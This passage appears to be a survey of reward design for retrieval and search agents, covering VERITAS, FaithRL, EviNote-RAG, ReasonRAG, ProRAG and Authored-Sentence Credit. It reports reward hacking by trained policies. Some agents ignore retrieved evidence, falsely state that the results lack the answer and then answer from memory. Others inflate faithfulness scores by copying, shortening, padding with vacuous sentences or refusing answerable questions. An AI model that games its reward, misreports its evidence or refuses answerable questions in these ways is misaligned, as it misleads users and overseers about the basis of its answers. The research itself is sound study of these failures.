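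Zhao and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on this reward alone, with the retrieved documents held fixed. On 512 questions, the mean label given by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied no reward during training, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers that failed the first check fell from 36% to 4%, so part of the gain came from the policy learning to cite. But the share reaching labels 5 to 7 also rose, from 19.1% to 40.2%. Training with a weaker reward model of the same kind left that share about ten points lower, which suggests that accuracy on the test cases carries over to training. The reward contained no term for correctness, so a policy could earn the top label by faithfully weighing sources that are all mistaken.

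## Rewards for the intermediate steps of search agents

A search agent, such as R3-RAG, chooses its own searches. It writes a thought, issues a query and receives passages, then repeats these steps until it answers. Relevance rewards can score the passages and support checkers can score the answer, but neither scores the reasoning in between.

Most training doesn't reward that reasoning directly. *Search-R1* (2025), the usual baseline, prompts the model to reason whenever it receives new information and lets it search any number of times. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. This works well for correctness, with relative improvements of 41% and 20% over ordinary RAG for two models. *ARBOR* (2026) notes that search agents still learn almost exclusively from final answers, plus a penalty for malformed output.

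Suppose someone asks where the designer of the Ostrey Bridge was born, and the reward depends only on the final answer. One agent searches for the designer, finds the name Ines Falk, searches again and reads that Falk was born in Tarnholm. A second agent runs the same first search, falsely writes that the results do not name the designer, and answers "Tarnholm" from what it learned in earlier training. Both get a reward of 1, so training reinforces the second agent's false statement as well as the first agent's careful reading. A third agent searches well but misreads the last passage and answers incorrectly. It gets 0, so training discourages its good searches too.

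Real agents take the second agent's shortcut. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes agents that retrieve evidence, ignore it and guess from memory.

### Three links between the evidence and the answer

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERITAS, a method that splits an agent's work into three links and turns two of them into rewards.

| Link | Condition | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
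| Thought to query | The query follows from a gap that the preceding thought identified | A judge model, compared with an entailment model |
| Passages to thought | The thought is a valid summary of the new passages, or a valid deduction from them | A judge model |
| Thought to answer | The last thought supports the answer | The answer appears word for word in the last thought |

Only the middle link involves the retrieved evidence. An answer copied from a false thought still satisfies the thought-to-answer condition, so a reader can trace an answer to the passages only if the last two links both hold. Even then, the written thought may not have produced the answer.

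The measure of the middle link is also looser than its definition. The judge is prompted to check only whether the thought "considers" the retrieved information. In one example, Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. Its search returned a biography of Walter Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that the results were mostly about Walter Sachs and that they did not mention Goldman's husband. It then repeated its query and answered "partner", a word the biography uses for the son. Zhou and colleagues present this as a failure of the middle link, but the thought does consider the biography, so a judge that took the prompt literally could pass it.

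### What agents trained on outcomes do with their evidence

The next table gives HotpotQA results for four 7-billion-parameter agents, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. ReSearch (*ReSearch*, 2025) learned to search from outcomes alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. DeSA was also trained on outcomes.

| Agent | Correct answers | Thought to query | Passages to thought | Thought to answer |
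|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

Even with the lenient prompt, more than two in five of Search-R1's thoughts failed to take account of the passages just retrieved. The most useful comparison is between the two versions of Search-R1. Adding a reward for well-formed output cut the score for the middle link by more than half but left correctness almost unchanged, so monitoring only correct answers would not have revealed the problem. When Zhou and colleagues read the traces, they found that the version with this reward often issued its next query without discussing the results it had just retrieved. It also tended to keep searching until it hit the limit and had to answer.

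DeSA's score of 0.256 contradicts Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that all the agents link their queries well to their thoughts. The conclusion holds for Search-R1, the agent they later trained.

### Distilling a judge into a reward model

Calling a large judge for every thought during training would be too slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues distilled the judge by training a smaller model to reproduce its verdicts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's attempts as 1 or 0. Each example paired retrieved passages with the thought that followed. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 of the examples and kept the other 3,000 for testing.

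Fine-tuning raised the small model's agreement with Claude from 75.3% to 89.9%. There was little room for further improvement, because Claude's own labels matched only 92.0% of the time when it labelled the test examples again. The small model also matched 91 of 100 labels by one of the paper's authors, compared with 85 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 100 examples from a single annotator are too little evidence to conclude that the small model is more accurate than its teacher.

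All of the small model's training examples came from one agent, and its agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied a good deal when it scored other agents. The table shows their agreement on Natural Questions as kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.

| Agent scored | Judge passes | Small model passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 68.5% | 71.2% | 88.0% | 0.689 |
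| ReSearch | 70.7% | 72.0% | 87.8% | 0.645 |
| DeSA, 3 billion parameters | 18.2% | 17.7% | 96.2% | 0.881 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 24.1% | 33.9% | 73.2% | 0.384 |

On the last agent, a rule that failed every thought would have agreed with the judge 75.9% of the time, more often than the small model did. The small model also passed too many of this agent's thoughts, even though the agent skips over its evidence, which the reward is meant to discourage. This matters because a policy changes during training, and if it drifts toward a style the reward model has not encountered, the 89.9% agreement figure no longer applies to its rewards.

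### Adding the rewards together

The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{passages}\to\text{thought}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{thought}\to\text{answer}}$$

The thought-to-query link has a weight of zero because Search-R1 already did well on it. A fully faithful attempt that ends in a wrong answer earns 0.07, and an unfaithful one with the right answer earns 1, so the faithfulness terms mainly separate attempts that are equally correct. Raising either weight above 0.05 lowered accuracy.

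Zhou and colleagues also delayed the faithfulness terms. They trained the policy on correctness alone for the first pass through the data, then gradually raised the other weights over the next half pass. The figures below are averages over seven question sets.

| Training | Correct answers | Passages to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
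| Adding the passages-to-thought reward | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Adding both rewards | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |
| Passages-to-thought reward without the delay | 0.433 | 0.766 | not reported |

The gain in the middle link is less certain than it looks, because the same small model supplied both the reward and the scores. Zhou and colleagues defend their evaluation by noting that a different Claude model judged the outcome-trained agents, but they did not use that judge on the agents they trained themselves. The score also rose much more on Natural Questions (from 0.762 to 0.933) than on 2WikiMultiHopQA (from 0.349 to 0.354), where questions need several searches.

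The other two columns are better evidence because both rely on string matching. Correctness rose by 1.6 points, and two of three repeat runs came within 0.2 points of the reported score. The thought-to-answer score rose by six points even when the policy received no reward for it.

Without the delay, the middle link scored highest and the gain in correctness almost vanished. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it might also be a real trade-off between faithfulness and correctness. Distinguishing the two would require a held-out evaluator. The policy trained without the delay stayed closer to its starting point than the one trained with it, and its choices became more predictable. The problem was therefore too little exploration rather than too much drift, so a stronger KL penalty would not have helped.

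### Plus or minus one for each sentence

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, score the reasoning more finely. Their method, FaithRL, uses a support checker to compare every sentence of the reasoning with the passages. (An unrelated method of the same name, in *FaithRL* (2026), limits positive updates to faithful steps and concentrates penalties on unfaithful ones.) Each question comes with its passages, so the models do not search, and the experiments cover only how they reason about evidence they already have.

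The experiments used small reasoning models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gave faithful answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but the answer and every sentence of the reasoning were both faithful in only 6% of cases. Training it using GRPO with rewards only for correct answers made its answers more faithful but its reasoning less so. This is more direct evidence that outcome rewards can damage reasoning than VERITAS provides, because VERITAS has no comparable measurement from before and after training.

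False steps can matter even when the final answer is right, because some reflect misreadings that can cause errors in other answers. Nie and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2 turn false steps from correctly answered questions into new questions about the same articles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. That figure overstates the typical risk, because the test kept only the question that caused the most errors out of every five.

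The checker is HHEM-2.1, a small model from the company Vectara. On 200 responses checked by hand, it reached a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. Leaving aside a separate penalty for repeated phrases, the reward for a sentence of reasoning is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the final answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is right but the sentence is unsupported} \\ \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2\,L) & \text{if the answer is right and the sentence is supported} \end{cases}$$

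where $L$ counts repetitions. Every token in the sentence receives this reward, and its advantage is the reward minus the average over all tokens in the group. Like R3-RAG's relevance reward, the formula penalises good steps that happen to precede a wrong answer.

### True sentences that add nothing

The term $L$ is meant to counter reward hacking. Without it, every supported sentence in a correct attempt earned +1, whether or not it helped answer the question, so the policy learned to write true but unhelpful sentences.

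Nie and colleagues print one such trace. The question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model wrote that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and Ringo Lam directed *Wild City*, then repeated this many times in slightly different words, often adding that it "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both birth dates once but never compared them, which is the same problem as the empty bridge answer, but within the reasoning.

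The remedy is to reduce the reward for repeated sentences. For each sentence, the program finds the earlier sentence with the highest vector similarity. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the checker accepts the new sentence, the new sentence counts as a repetition of the earlier one. The first repetition earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. A reward of zero still discourages a sentence if the group's average reward is positive.

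This design avoids penalising long reasoning too heavily. A simpler version, which penalised a sentence for every similar one before it, gave larger penalties in 71% of the long responses that triggered a penalty. But under the chosen version, a policy could still repeat itself with little or no penalty by varying the wording enough to keep similarity below 0.9, or by spreading its repetitions over several earlier sentences so that no single count grows large.

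When the checker rejects a sentence, FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before it and resamples the rest from the policy. The two attempts share a faithful beginning and differ only afterwards, so any difference in reward applies only to the part that went wrong. The ablation below uses the 1.5-billion-parameter model and averages results over five question sets. Qwen3-32B, a larger model that supplied no reward, judged whether answers were faithful.

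| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy (word overlap, F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO on correct answers alone | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Full FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the similarity penalty | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the repeated-phrase penalty | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |

The similarity penalty made the smallest difference, about two points of faithfulness and one of accuracy, and resampling made the largest. Without resampling, training with the sentence rewards made answers hardly more faithful, and they were less faithful than those of the model trained on correctness alone. Oddly, rewarding correct answers lowered accuracy in the second row, so that baseline may be weak.

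The rewards apply to reasoning, which the table does not cover. In a separate test on the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Padding the reasoning with true sentences would also lower that share, so the share among the sentences that mattered most to each answer is more informative. It fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. Nie and colleagues identified these sentences by deleting sentences and measuring how much harder the answer became to predict.

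### Notes that support the right answer

Other rewards for intermediate steps use the reference answer. In *EviNote-RAG* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes notes on the retrieved passages before it answers, marking what is important and what is uncertain. A small entailment model then scores whether the last note supports a claim built from the reference answer, such as "Tarnholm is the answer to 'Where was the designer of the Ostrey Bridge born?'"

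If the output is well formed, a correct answer earns 1 plus this score, and a wrong answer earns 0.1 plus the score if the notes have the required markings. A good note is therefore worth almost as much as a correct answer, whereas the main faithfulness term in VERITAS is worth only a twentieth as much.

This reward measures whether a note is useful for reaching the reference answer, not whether the passages support it. The entailment model never receives the passages, so a note saying that Falk was born in Tarnholm scores just as well if no passage mentions Falk's birthplace. A note that accurately reports a misprinted passage scores badly.

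The entailment reward itself improved correctness only slightly. Average F1 over seven question sets was 45.7 for Search-R1, 52.8 with the notes, and 54.4 after Dai and colleagues added the reward. Almost four-fifths of that last improvement came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and the score on PopQA fell from 52.4 to 49.1.

### Estimating a step's value from its continuations

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, and a model trained to give one is a process reward model. The most common way to find out what a step is worth is to try many continuations and count how often they succeed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, do this in a system called ReasonRAG. After the first $t$ steps, a model completes the attempt $k$ times, and the value is

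$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the correctness of the $i$-th final answer, $n_i$ is the number of steps in that attempt, and $\alpha$ is at most 1, which favours short attempts. A tree search spends most of the effort on promising branches.

The discount can reward an agent for not looking at evidence. With $\alpha = 0.9$, answering correctly from memory takes one step and earns 0.90, while doing so after searching and extracting evidence twice takes five steps and earns 0.59.

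In ReasonRAG, GPT-4o wrote the attempts, and comparing steps that branched from the same point gave 13,289 preference pairs. ReasonRAG uses these pairs directly for DPO and trains no reward model, although it belongs to the same family of methods. On five question sets, the model answered 34.5% of questions correctly, compared with 21.3% for outcome training on about the same number of questions and 32.0% for outcome training on twice as many. GPT-4o's involvement explains only part of ReasonRAG's advantage over outcome training, because a model trained just to imitate the preferred steps reached 23.9%.

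Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *ProRAG*, object that a step can earn a high value because it led to a correct answer, even if the step itself contains errors or unsupported assumptions. They also run a tree search, but then have GPT-4o compare steps that branch from the same point and choose the more logically valid one. A process reward model learns from 8,255 such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. During reinforcement learning, each token's advantage combines the two signals:

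$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,A_{\text{step}}$$

Average F1 was 46.7 with $\beta = 0$, peaked at 49.2 with $\beta = 0.3$, and fell to 46.8 with $\beta = 0.9$. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the reward model's errors. They also report scoring seven points higher than ReasonRAG, but their ReasonRAG scores are identical to those in the original ReasonRAG paper, which used an older, smaller base model.

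Trying out continuations is resource-intensive for search agents because each one needs its own searches, as *ARBOR* points out. Several newer methods avoid this. *OASES* (2026) estimates how well the agent could answer after each search ($\gamma_t$) and rewards the improvement, $g_t = \gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1}$. If the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 after the first search and to 0.9 after the second, the searches earn 0.2 and 0.6. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes CriticSearch, in which a fixed model reviews each step afterwards using the reference answer, and SmartSearch, which scores queries for novelty and usefulness.

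### Faithful steps and useful steps

Two invented thoughts illustrate how these rewards differ in what they measure. Suppose the first search returned only the three original bridge passages, none of which gives Falk's birthplace.

| Reward | "Ines Falk was born in Tarnholm" (true, unsupported) | "The bridge carries some 20,000 vehicles a day" (supported, no help) |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS, passages to thought | Should fail | Passes |
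| FaithRL, if the final answer is right | −1 | +1 |
| EviNote-RAG, if this is the last note | High | Low |
| ReasonRAG | High | Lower |
| ProRAG | Depends on the learned model | Depends on the learned model |

FaithRL's sentence score measures faithfulness, and VERITAS's middle link measures it loosely. The rewards in EviNote-RAG, ReasonRAG and OASES measure only how useful a step is for reaching a correct answer. ProRAG's reward partly measures faithfulness, because its judge checks whether a step makes unsupported assumptions, but the judge's single verdict also covers every other kind of logical error. EviNote-RAG, ReasonRAG and ProRAG report their gains in correct answers, so it remains unknown whether training on useful steps makes an agent's reasoning more faithful to its evidence or less.

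## Gaming faithfulness rewards by copying, writing less and refusing

As the bridge answers showed, a support checker gives full credit to copied and empty sentences. A policy trained on the share of supported sentences can therefore raise its reward without getting better at writing supported claims of its own. Pham and colleagues trained four models against such a reward and tracked what they wrote to measure how much this happens. Researchers working on summaries had encountered the copying problem some years earlier.

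### Copying in summarisation

Durmus, He and Diab observed in *FEQA* (2020) that factual errors became more common as summaries moved further from the wording of the source. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues tested this more directly in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021). They varied only how strongly decoding favoured or penalised copying long phrases from the article in one trained news summariser. People judged 94.8% of its summaries factual when decoding favoured copying, and 76.7% under the strongest penalty.

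A method can therefore look more faithful simply because it copies more. To control for this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021, *Faithful or Extractive?*) sorted training examples for headline writing into four groups by how much the headline copied, trained a model on each group, and had people rate the results. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source and was faithful 72% of the time, while the one that copied most took 87% and was faithful 89% of the time.

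These control models show how much faithfulness to expect at each level of copying. Loss truncation, a published method for reducing errors, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of words from the source from 76.1% to 79.6%. Linear interpolation between the two nearest control models gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so copying alone could explain the whole gain. Faithfulness can also improve without more copying. Ladhak and colleagues trained a selector to pick the least copied headline that a checker accepted, and it was more faithful than the ordinary model while copying less, with 84.2% faithfulness and 64.6% of words from the source.

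Reinforcement learning produced a mild version of the same shift. With a weak KL penalty, Roit and colleagues' entailment reward raised the share of accepted summaries from 63.9% to 94.7%. The summaries also shrank from 21.7 words to 17.7 and took 75% of their words from the article, up from 69%. Human raters still preferred the new summaries on most measures. They judged 57% fully supported, up from 27%, and found that more captured the main point. Each summary was one sentence, which perhaps left the policy little room to make summaries worse by writing less.

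### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

For long answers, Pham and colleagues find every run of five or more words that also appears word for word in the passages. They label a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall inside these runs, and as authored otherwise.

A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given the question instead of the passages. For example, "The Ostrey Bridge has a designer" is vacuous because it follows from a question asking who designed the bridge. An authored sentence is grounded if the passages support it and it is not vacuous.

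Before any training, models make more mistakes in sentences they write themselves than in sentences they copy. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need answers several sentences long, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Human labels on 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth show a similar gap, with errors in 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves and 1.9% of copied ones.

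So the checker's higher scores for copied sentences are mostly accurate, unlike the scores in the video-search case, where longer rewrites scored well because of a bias in the relevance model. But an accurate score can still mislead, because a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source and doesn't show how well the model states facts in its own words.

### Why copying raises the reward

Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and $s_a$ the share of authored sentences that it accepts. The faithfulness reward is the weighted average of the two rates:

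$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

The reward rises linearly with copying as long as $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$. Suppose a policy writes ten sentences, and the checker accepts every copied sentence and 80% of the authored ones.

| Sentences copied | Authored and supported | Authored and unsupported | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

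The reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9 even though one in five of the sentences the policy writes itself is still unsupported, and it reaches 1.0 when the policy writes no sentences of its own.

Counting errors only among authored sentences does not fully solve the problem. If the policy replaces its two unsupported sentences with quotations and leaves the other eight unchanged, its authored error rate falls from 20% to 0, but it still writes only eight supported sentences. Pham and colleagues therefore track both the authored error rate, as judged by Gemma-4-31B, which supplies no reward, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer, as measured by a checker that also plays no part in training.

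Faithfulness rewards favour copying even when they are used only to select answers, without training the policy. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers from each model before training it and kept the one with the highest reward. For every model and question set, the selected answers contained more copied text than average. Best-of-n selection with a support checker has the same bias.

### What each training method did

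They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions in several ways. The table gives results on ASQA. Copied text is the share of words inside matching runs. The vacuous share counts only authored sentences that the checker accepted. Exact match is the share of reference facts that appear in the answer.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
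| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO nearly reached the maximum reward while the answers became much less useful. By the end of training, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Shortening an answer raises the reward for the same reason copying does. An answer with three supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0.75, and deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 1.0. Deleting two of the supported sentences as well leaves the score at 1.0.

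Llama 3.1 8B gamed the reward differently, by writing vague sentences. After plain GRPO, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8, but exact match fell to 0.5. Copied text made up under 5% of the answers, so someone monitoring only copying would have thought the model was improving.

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level on Qwen3.5-9B, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. The effect was much worse on questions from ELI5 and ExpertQA, where the passages often don't contain a ready-made answer. The two Qwen models trained this way refused between 44% and 76% of those questions. On the two Llama models, copying rose instead under the same penalty. A stronger penalty would probably reduce both the intended improvement and the shortcuts.

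The copy penalty subtracts $\lambda\,c(y)$ from the reward, where $c(y)$ is the share of copied text in the answer. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ equal to the gap $s_c - s_a$, which was 0.071 for this model, so that copying a sentence would earn no more than writing one. The policy stopped copying but began refusing, and it declined 80% of the time across all five question sets. For the four models combined, almost half of the refusals under this penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

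Refusing earned a high reward because the checker must usually have accepted sentences such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question", which contain no copied text to penalise. In the bridge example, a refusal scored 0 when the checker treated it as an unsupported claim. If that had been common here, the average reward could not have reached 92.0, since almost two-thirds of the answers were refusals.

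DPO also increased copying, even when the two answers in each pair had nearly equal amounts of copied text and similar numbers of sentences. Preferring the better-supported answer was enough to push the model towards the wording of the passages. These shifts were smaller than under plain GRPO, perhaps because DPO learned from a fixed set of answers that the model had written before this training.

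### How GRPO reinforces copied and grounded sentences alike

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose it compares two answers of three sentences each, and the reward is the fraction of sentences that are supported. The first answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, so its reward is 1. The second has two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 0.67. The advantages are +1 and −1, so the update makes the copied sentence more likely and both supported sentences in the second answer less likely.

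Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens in about 150,000 sentences from the untrained models. Among answers whose reward differed from the group average, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of copied sentences, 75.5% of grounded ones and 58.8% of vacuous ones, but only 20.7% of unsupported ones. So the advantage depends a good deal on whether a sentence is supported, but very little on whether the model wrote or copied it.

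They argue that GRPO makes the copying problem worse, but the reward itself seems to be the main cause. When they scored and compared sentences separately while still rewarding every supported sentence, the policy copied more than the untrained model in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes which sentences earn a reward and what each one is compared with. The credit for a sentence is the product of three tests:

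$$r_s = \mathbf{1}\left[c(y_s) < 0.5\right]\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[g(y_s, q) < \kappa\right]\cdot \phi\big(g(y_s, P)\big)$$

The first factor is 0 for a copied sentence. The second gives the checker the question $q$ instead of the passages, so it is 0 for a vacuous sentence. The third is the graded credit described earlier, which rises from 0 at the threshold $\kappa = 0.5$ to 1 at the checker's maximum score. The method needs no extra model, since the copy test matches strings and the other two factors use the same checker.

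ASC then gives each sentence its own advantage, using the sentence-level comparison described earlier. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the credits in the group:

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

The next table applies this to the copied, own-words, partly unsupported and empty answers about the bridge, with the probabilities invented for them earlier.

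| Sentence | Credit | Advantage under ASC | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences of the copied answer | 0 | −0.74 | +0.58 |
| "The bridge is the work of Ines Falk." | 0.91 | +1.51 | +0.58 |
| "The first vehicles crossed it in the spring of 1931." | 0.53 | +0.56 | +0.58 |
| "Ines Falk designed the bridge, which opened in May 1931." | 0.96 | +1.63 | −1.73 |
| "It was then the longest bridge in the country." | 0 | −0.74 | −1.73 |
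| Both sentences of the empty answer | 0 | −0.74 | +0.58 |

A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever another sentence earns credit. Training therefore can't reinforce copying, vacuous sentences or unsupported claims, at least as the tests define them.

The table also shows a drawback of ASC, which gives an accurate quotation the same −0.74 as the invented claim about the longest bridge. When a policy's uncertainty about how to restate a fact is high, ASC provides no incentive to quote the source rather than guess.

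### What ASC improved

Pham and colleagues compared ASC with three other training signals on four models and five question sets, three of which were not used in training. All the methods used the same checker and KL penalty. The table shows averages over the five question sets for two of the models.

| Model and training | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Refusals |
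|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Answer-level reward | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence-level reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 17.9% | 1.1 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| Answer-level reward | 12.5% | 1.1 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.4 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
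| Sentence-level reward | 10.7% | 1.0 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| ASC | 10.9% | 1.6 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

In all 20 combinations, ASC lowered the authored error rate, by a median of 38%, and increased the number of supported authored sentences, by a median of 46%. Models trained with ASC also copied less, refused less and wrote fewer vacuous sentences than the untrained model in every combination, and no other method did all of this.

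ASC's lead is less clear on error rate alone. The simple sentence-level reward had a lower average error rate on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their ranking if the policy copied, refused or wrote vacuous sentences over 3 percentage points more often than the untrained model, or if its answers shrank by more than 15%. ASC ranks first in 18 of 20 cases under that rule, but in only 8 if the 3-point limit is raised to 10. Anyone who doesn't mind a few points more copying might reasonably choose the simpler reward.

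The rise in supported authored sentences also overstates how much new information readers get, because paraphrasing a quotation raises the count without adding a fact. The share of key points from reference answers that the trained model conveyed is a better measure, and it rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of its original level on all four models.

ASC's benefit to whole answers is easier to see when copied sentences are included. With ASC, a held-out checker rejected a smaller share of all sentences in 18 of the 20 combinations. For Qwen3.5-9B on ELI5, the share fell from 27.4% to 20.6%.

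### Which parts mattered

The ablations changed one part of ASC at a time on Qwen3.5-9B.

| Version | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| Without the copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| Without the vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| One advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |

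Removing the copy test raised copying above the untrained model's 28.1%. The authored error rate fell slightly, as expected from the earlier example if a policy quotes where it would otherwise have made mistakes. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The last row, which uses ASC's tests but gives each answer a single advantage, helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of GRPO's comparison. Copying still stayed below its original level. The tests seem to account for most of the reduction in copying, while comparing individual sentences mainly makes the authored sentences more reliable.

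### What people found

Pham and colleagues had two annotators label sentences without knowing which model wrote them. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, the annotators read one random authored sentence from Llama 3.1 8B before training and one from the same model after ASC. They labeled 33.2% of the sentences from before training as unsupported, compared with 24.8% of those from after ASC ($p = 0.01$).

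That is a reduction of about a quarter. On the same model and questions, the automatic judge reported a drop from 27.9% to 17.4%, or 38%. The improvement is real but may be smaller than the judge's figure. The judge's absolute rates also depend on an unusual rule, which counts a sentence as an error only when the judge's probability of answering "Yes" is below $3.5\times10^{-10}$, a threshold chosen because it agreed best with human labels on part of RAGTruth.

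The annotators compared whole answers and preferred ASC in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12, calling the rest ties. With so few decided pairs, that lead could plausibly be due to chance. They preferred ASC to the answer-level reward by 28 to 14, which is stronger evidence of a preference. Two LLM judges, which compared many more pairs, rated ASC's answers about equal to the untrained model's, at 51.0% and 49.1%. The sentence-level reward scored slightly lower, at 49.5% and 48.0%.

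### Ways ASC could fail

The copy test detects only exact matches. A policy could evade it by writing "Ines Falk had designed the Ostrey Bridge upon winning a public competition", which shares no run of five words with the designer passage. Pham and colleagues checked for such near-copies and found fewer than before training in 17 of 20 combinations, and fewer authored sentences just under the 50% limit. A policy trained for longer or built on a larger model might still learn to evade the test this way, so the test needs monitoring.

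None of the three tests measures whether a sentence helps answer the question. A freshly worded sentence about the bridge's daily traffic would earn full credit even if the question were about the bridge's designer. The trained models show some signs of adding such sentences. Asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, Qwen3.5-4B explained the tax correctly and then added a sentence on whether jackpot winners can take their prize in instalments. FaithRL's policy padded its reasoning with true sentences for much the same reason.

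ASC's clearest weakness is that it gives refusals no credit, whether the checker rejects them or finds them vacuous, so the policy learns to answer almost everything. The untrained models' refusals were mostly justified, since the passages lacked the answer in 85% of those cases. ASC answered most of the questions they refused. In 181 pairs where ASC answered and the untrained model refused, the judge clearly favoured the refusal, and ASC's win rate was only 32%. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals.

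All four models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well ASC would work on larger ones.

### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, recommend nearly the opposite approach, in which models copy more. They compared answers from six models on RAGTruth and found that the models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. They also concluded that copied text gives readers a way to trace a claim.

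They measure copying in two ways. If $F$ is the set of copied fragments in an answer $A$, and $|\cdot|$ is length in tokens, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2.$$

A 20-token answer with two copied fragments of five tokens has a coverage of 0.5 and a density of 2.5. With one fragment of ten tokens, coverage is the same but density doubles to 5.

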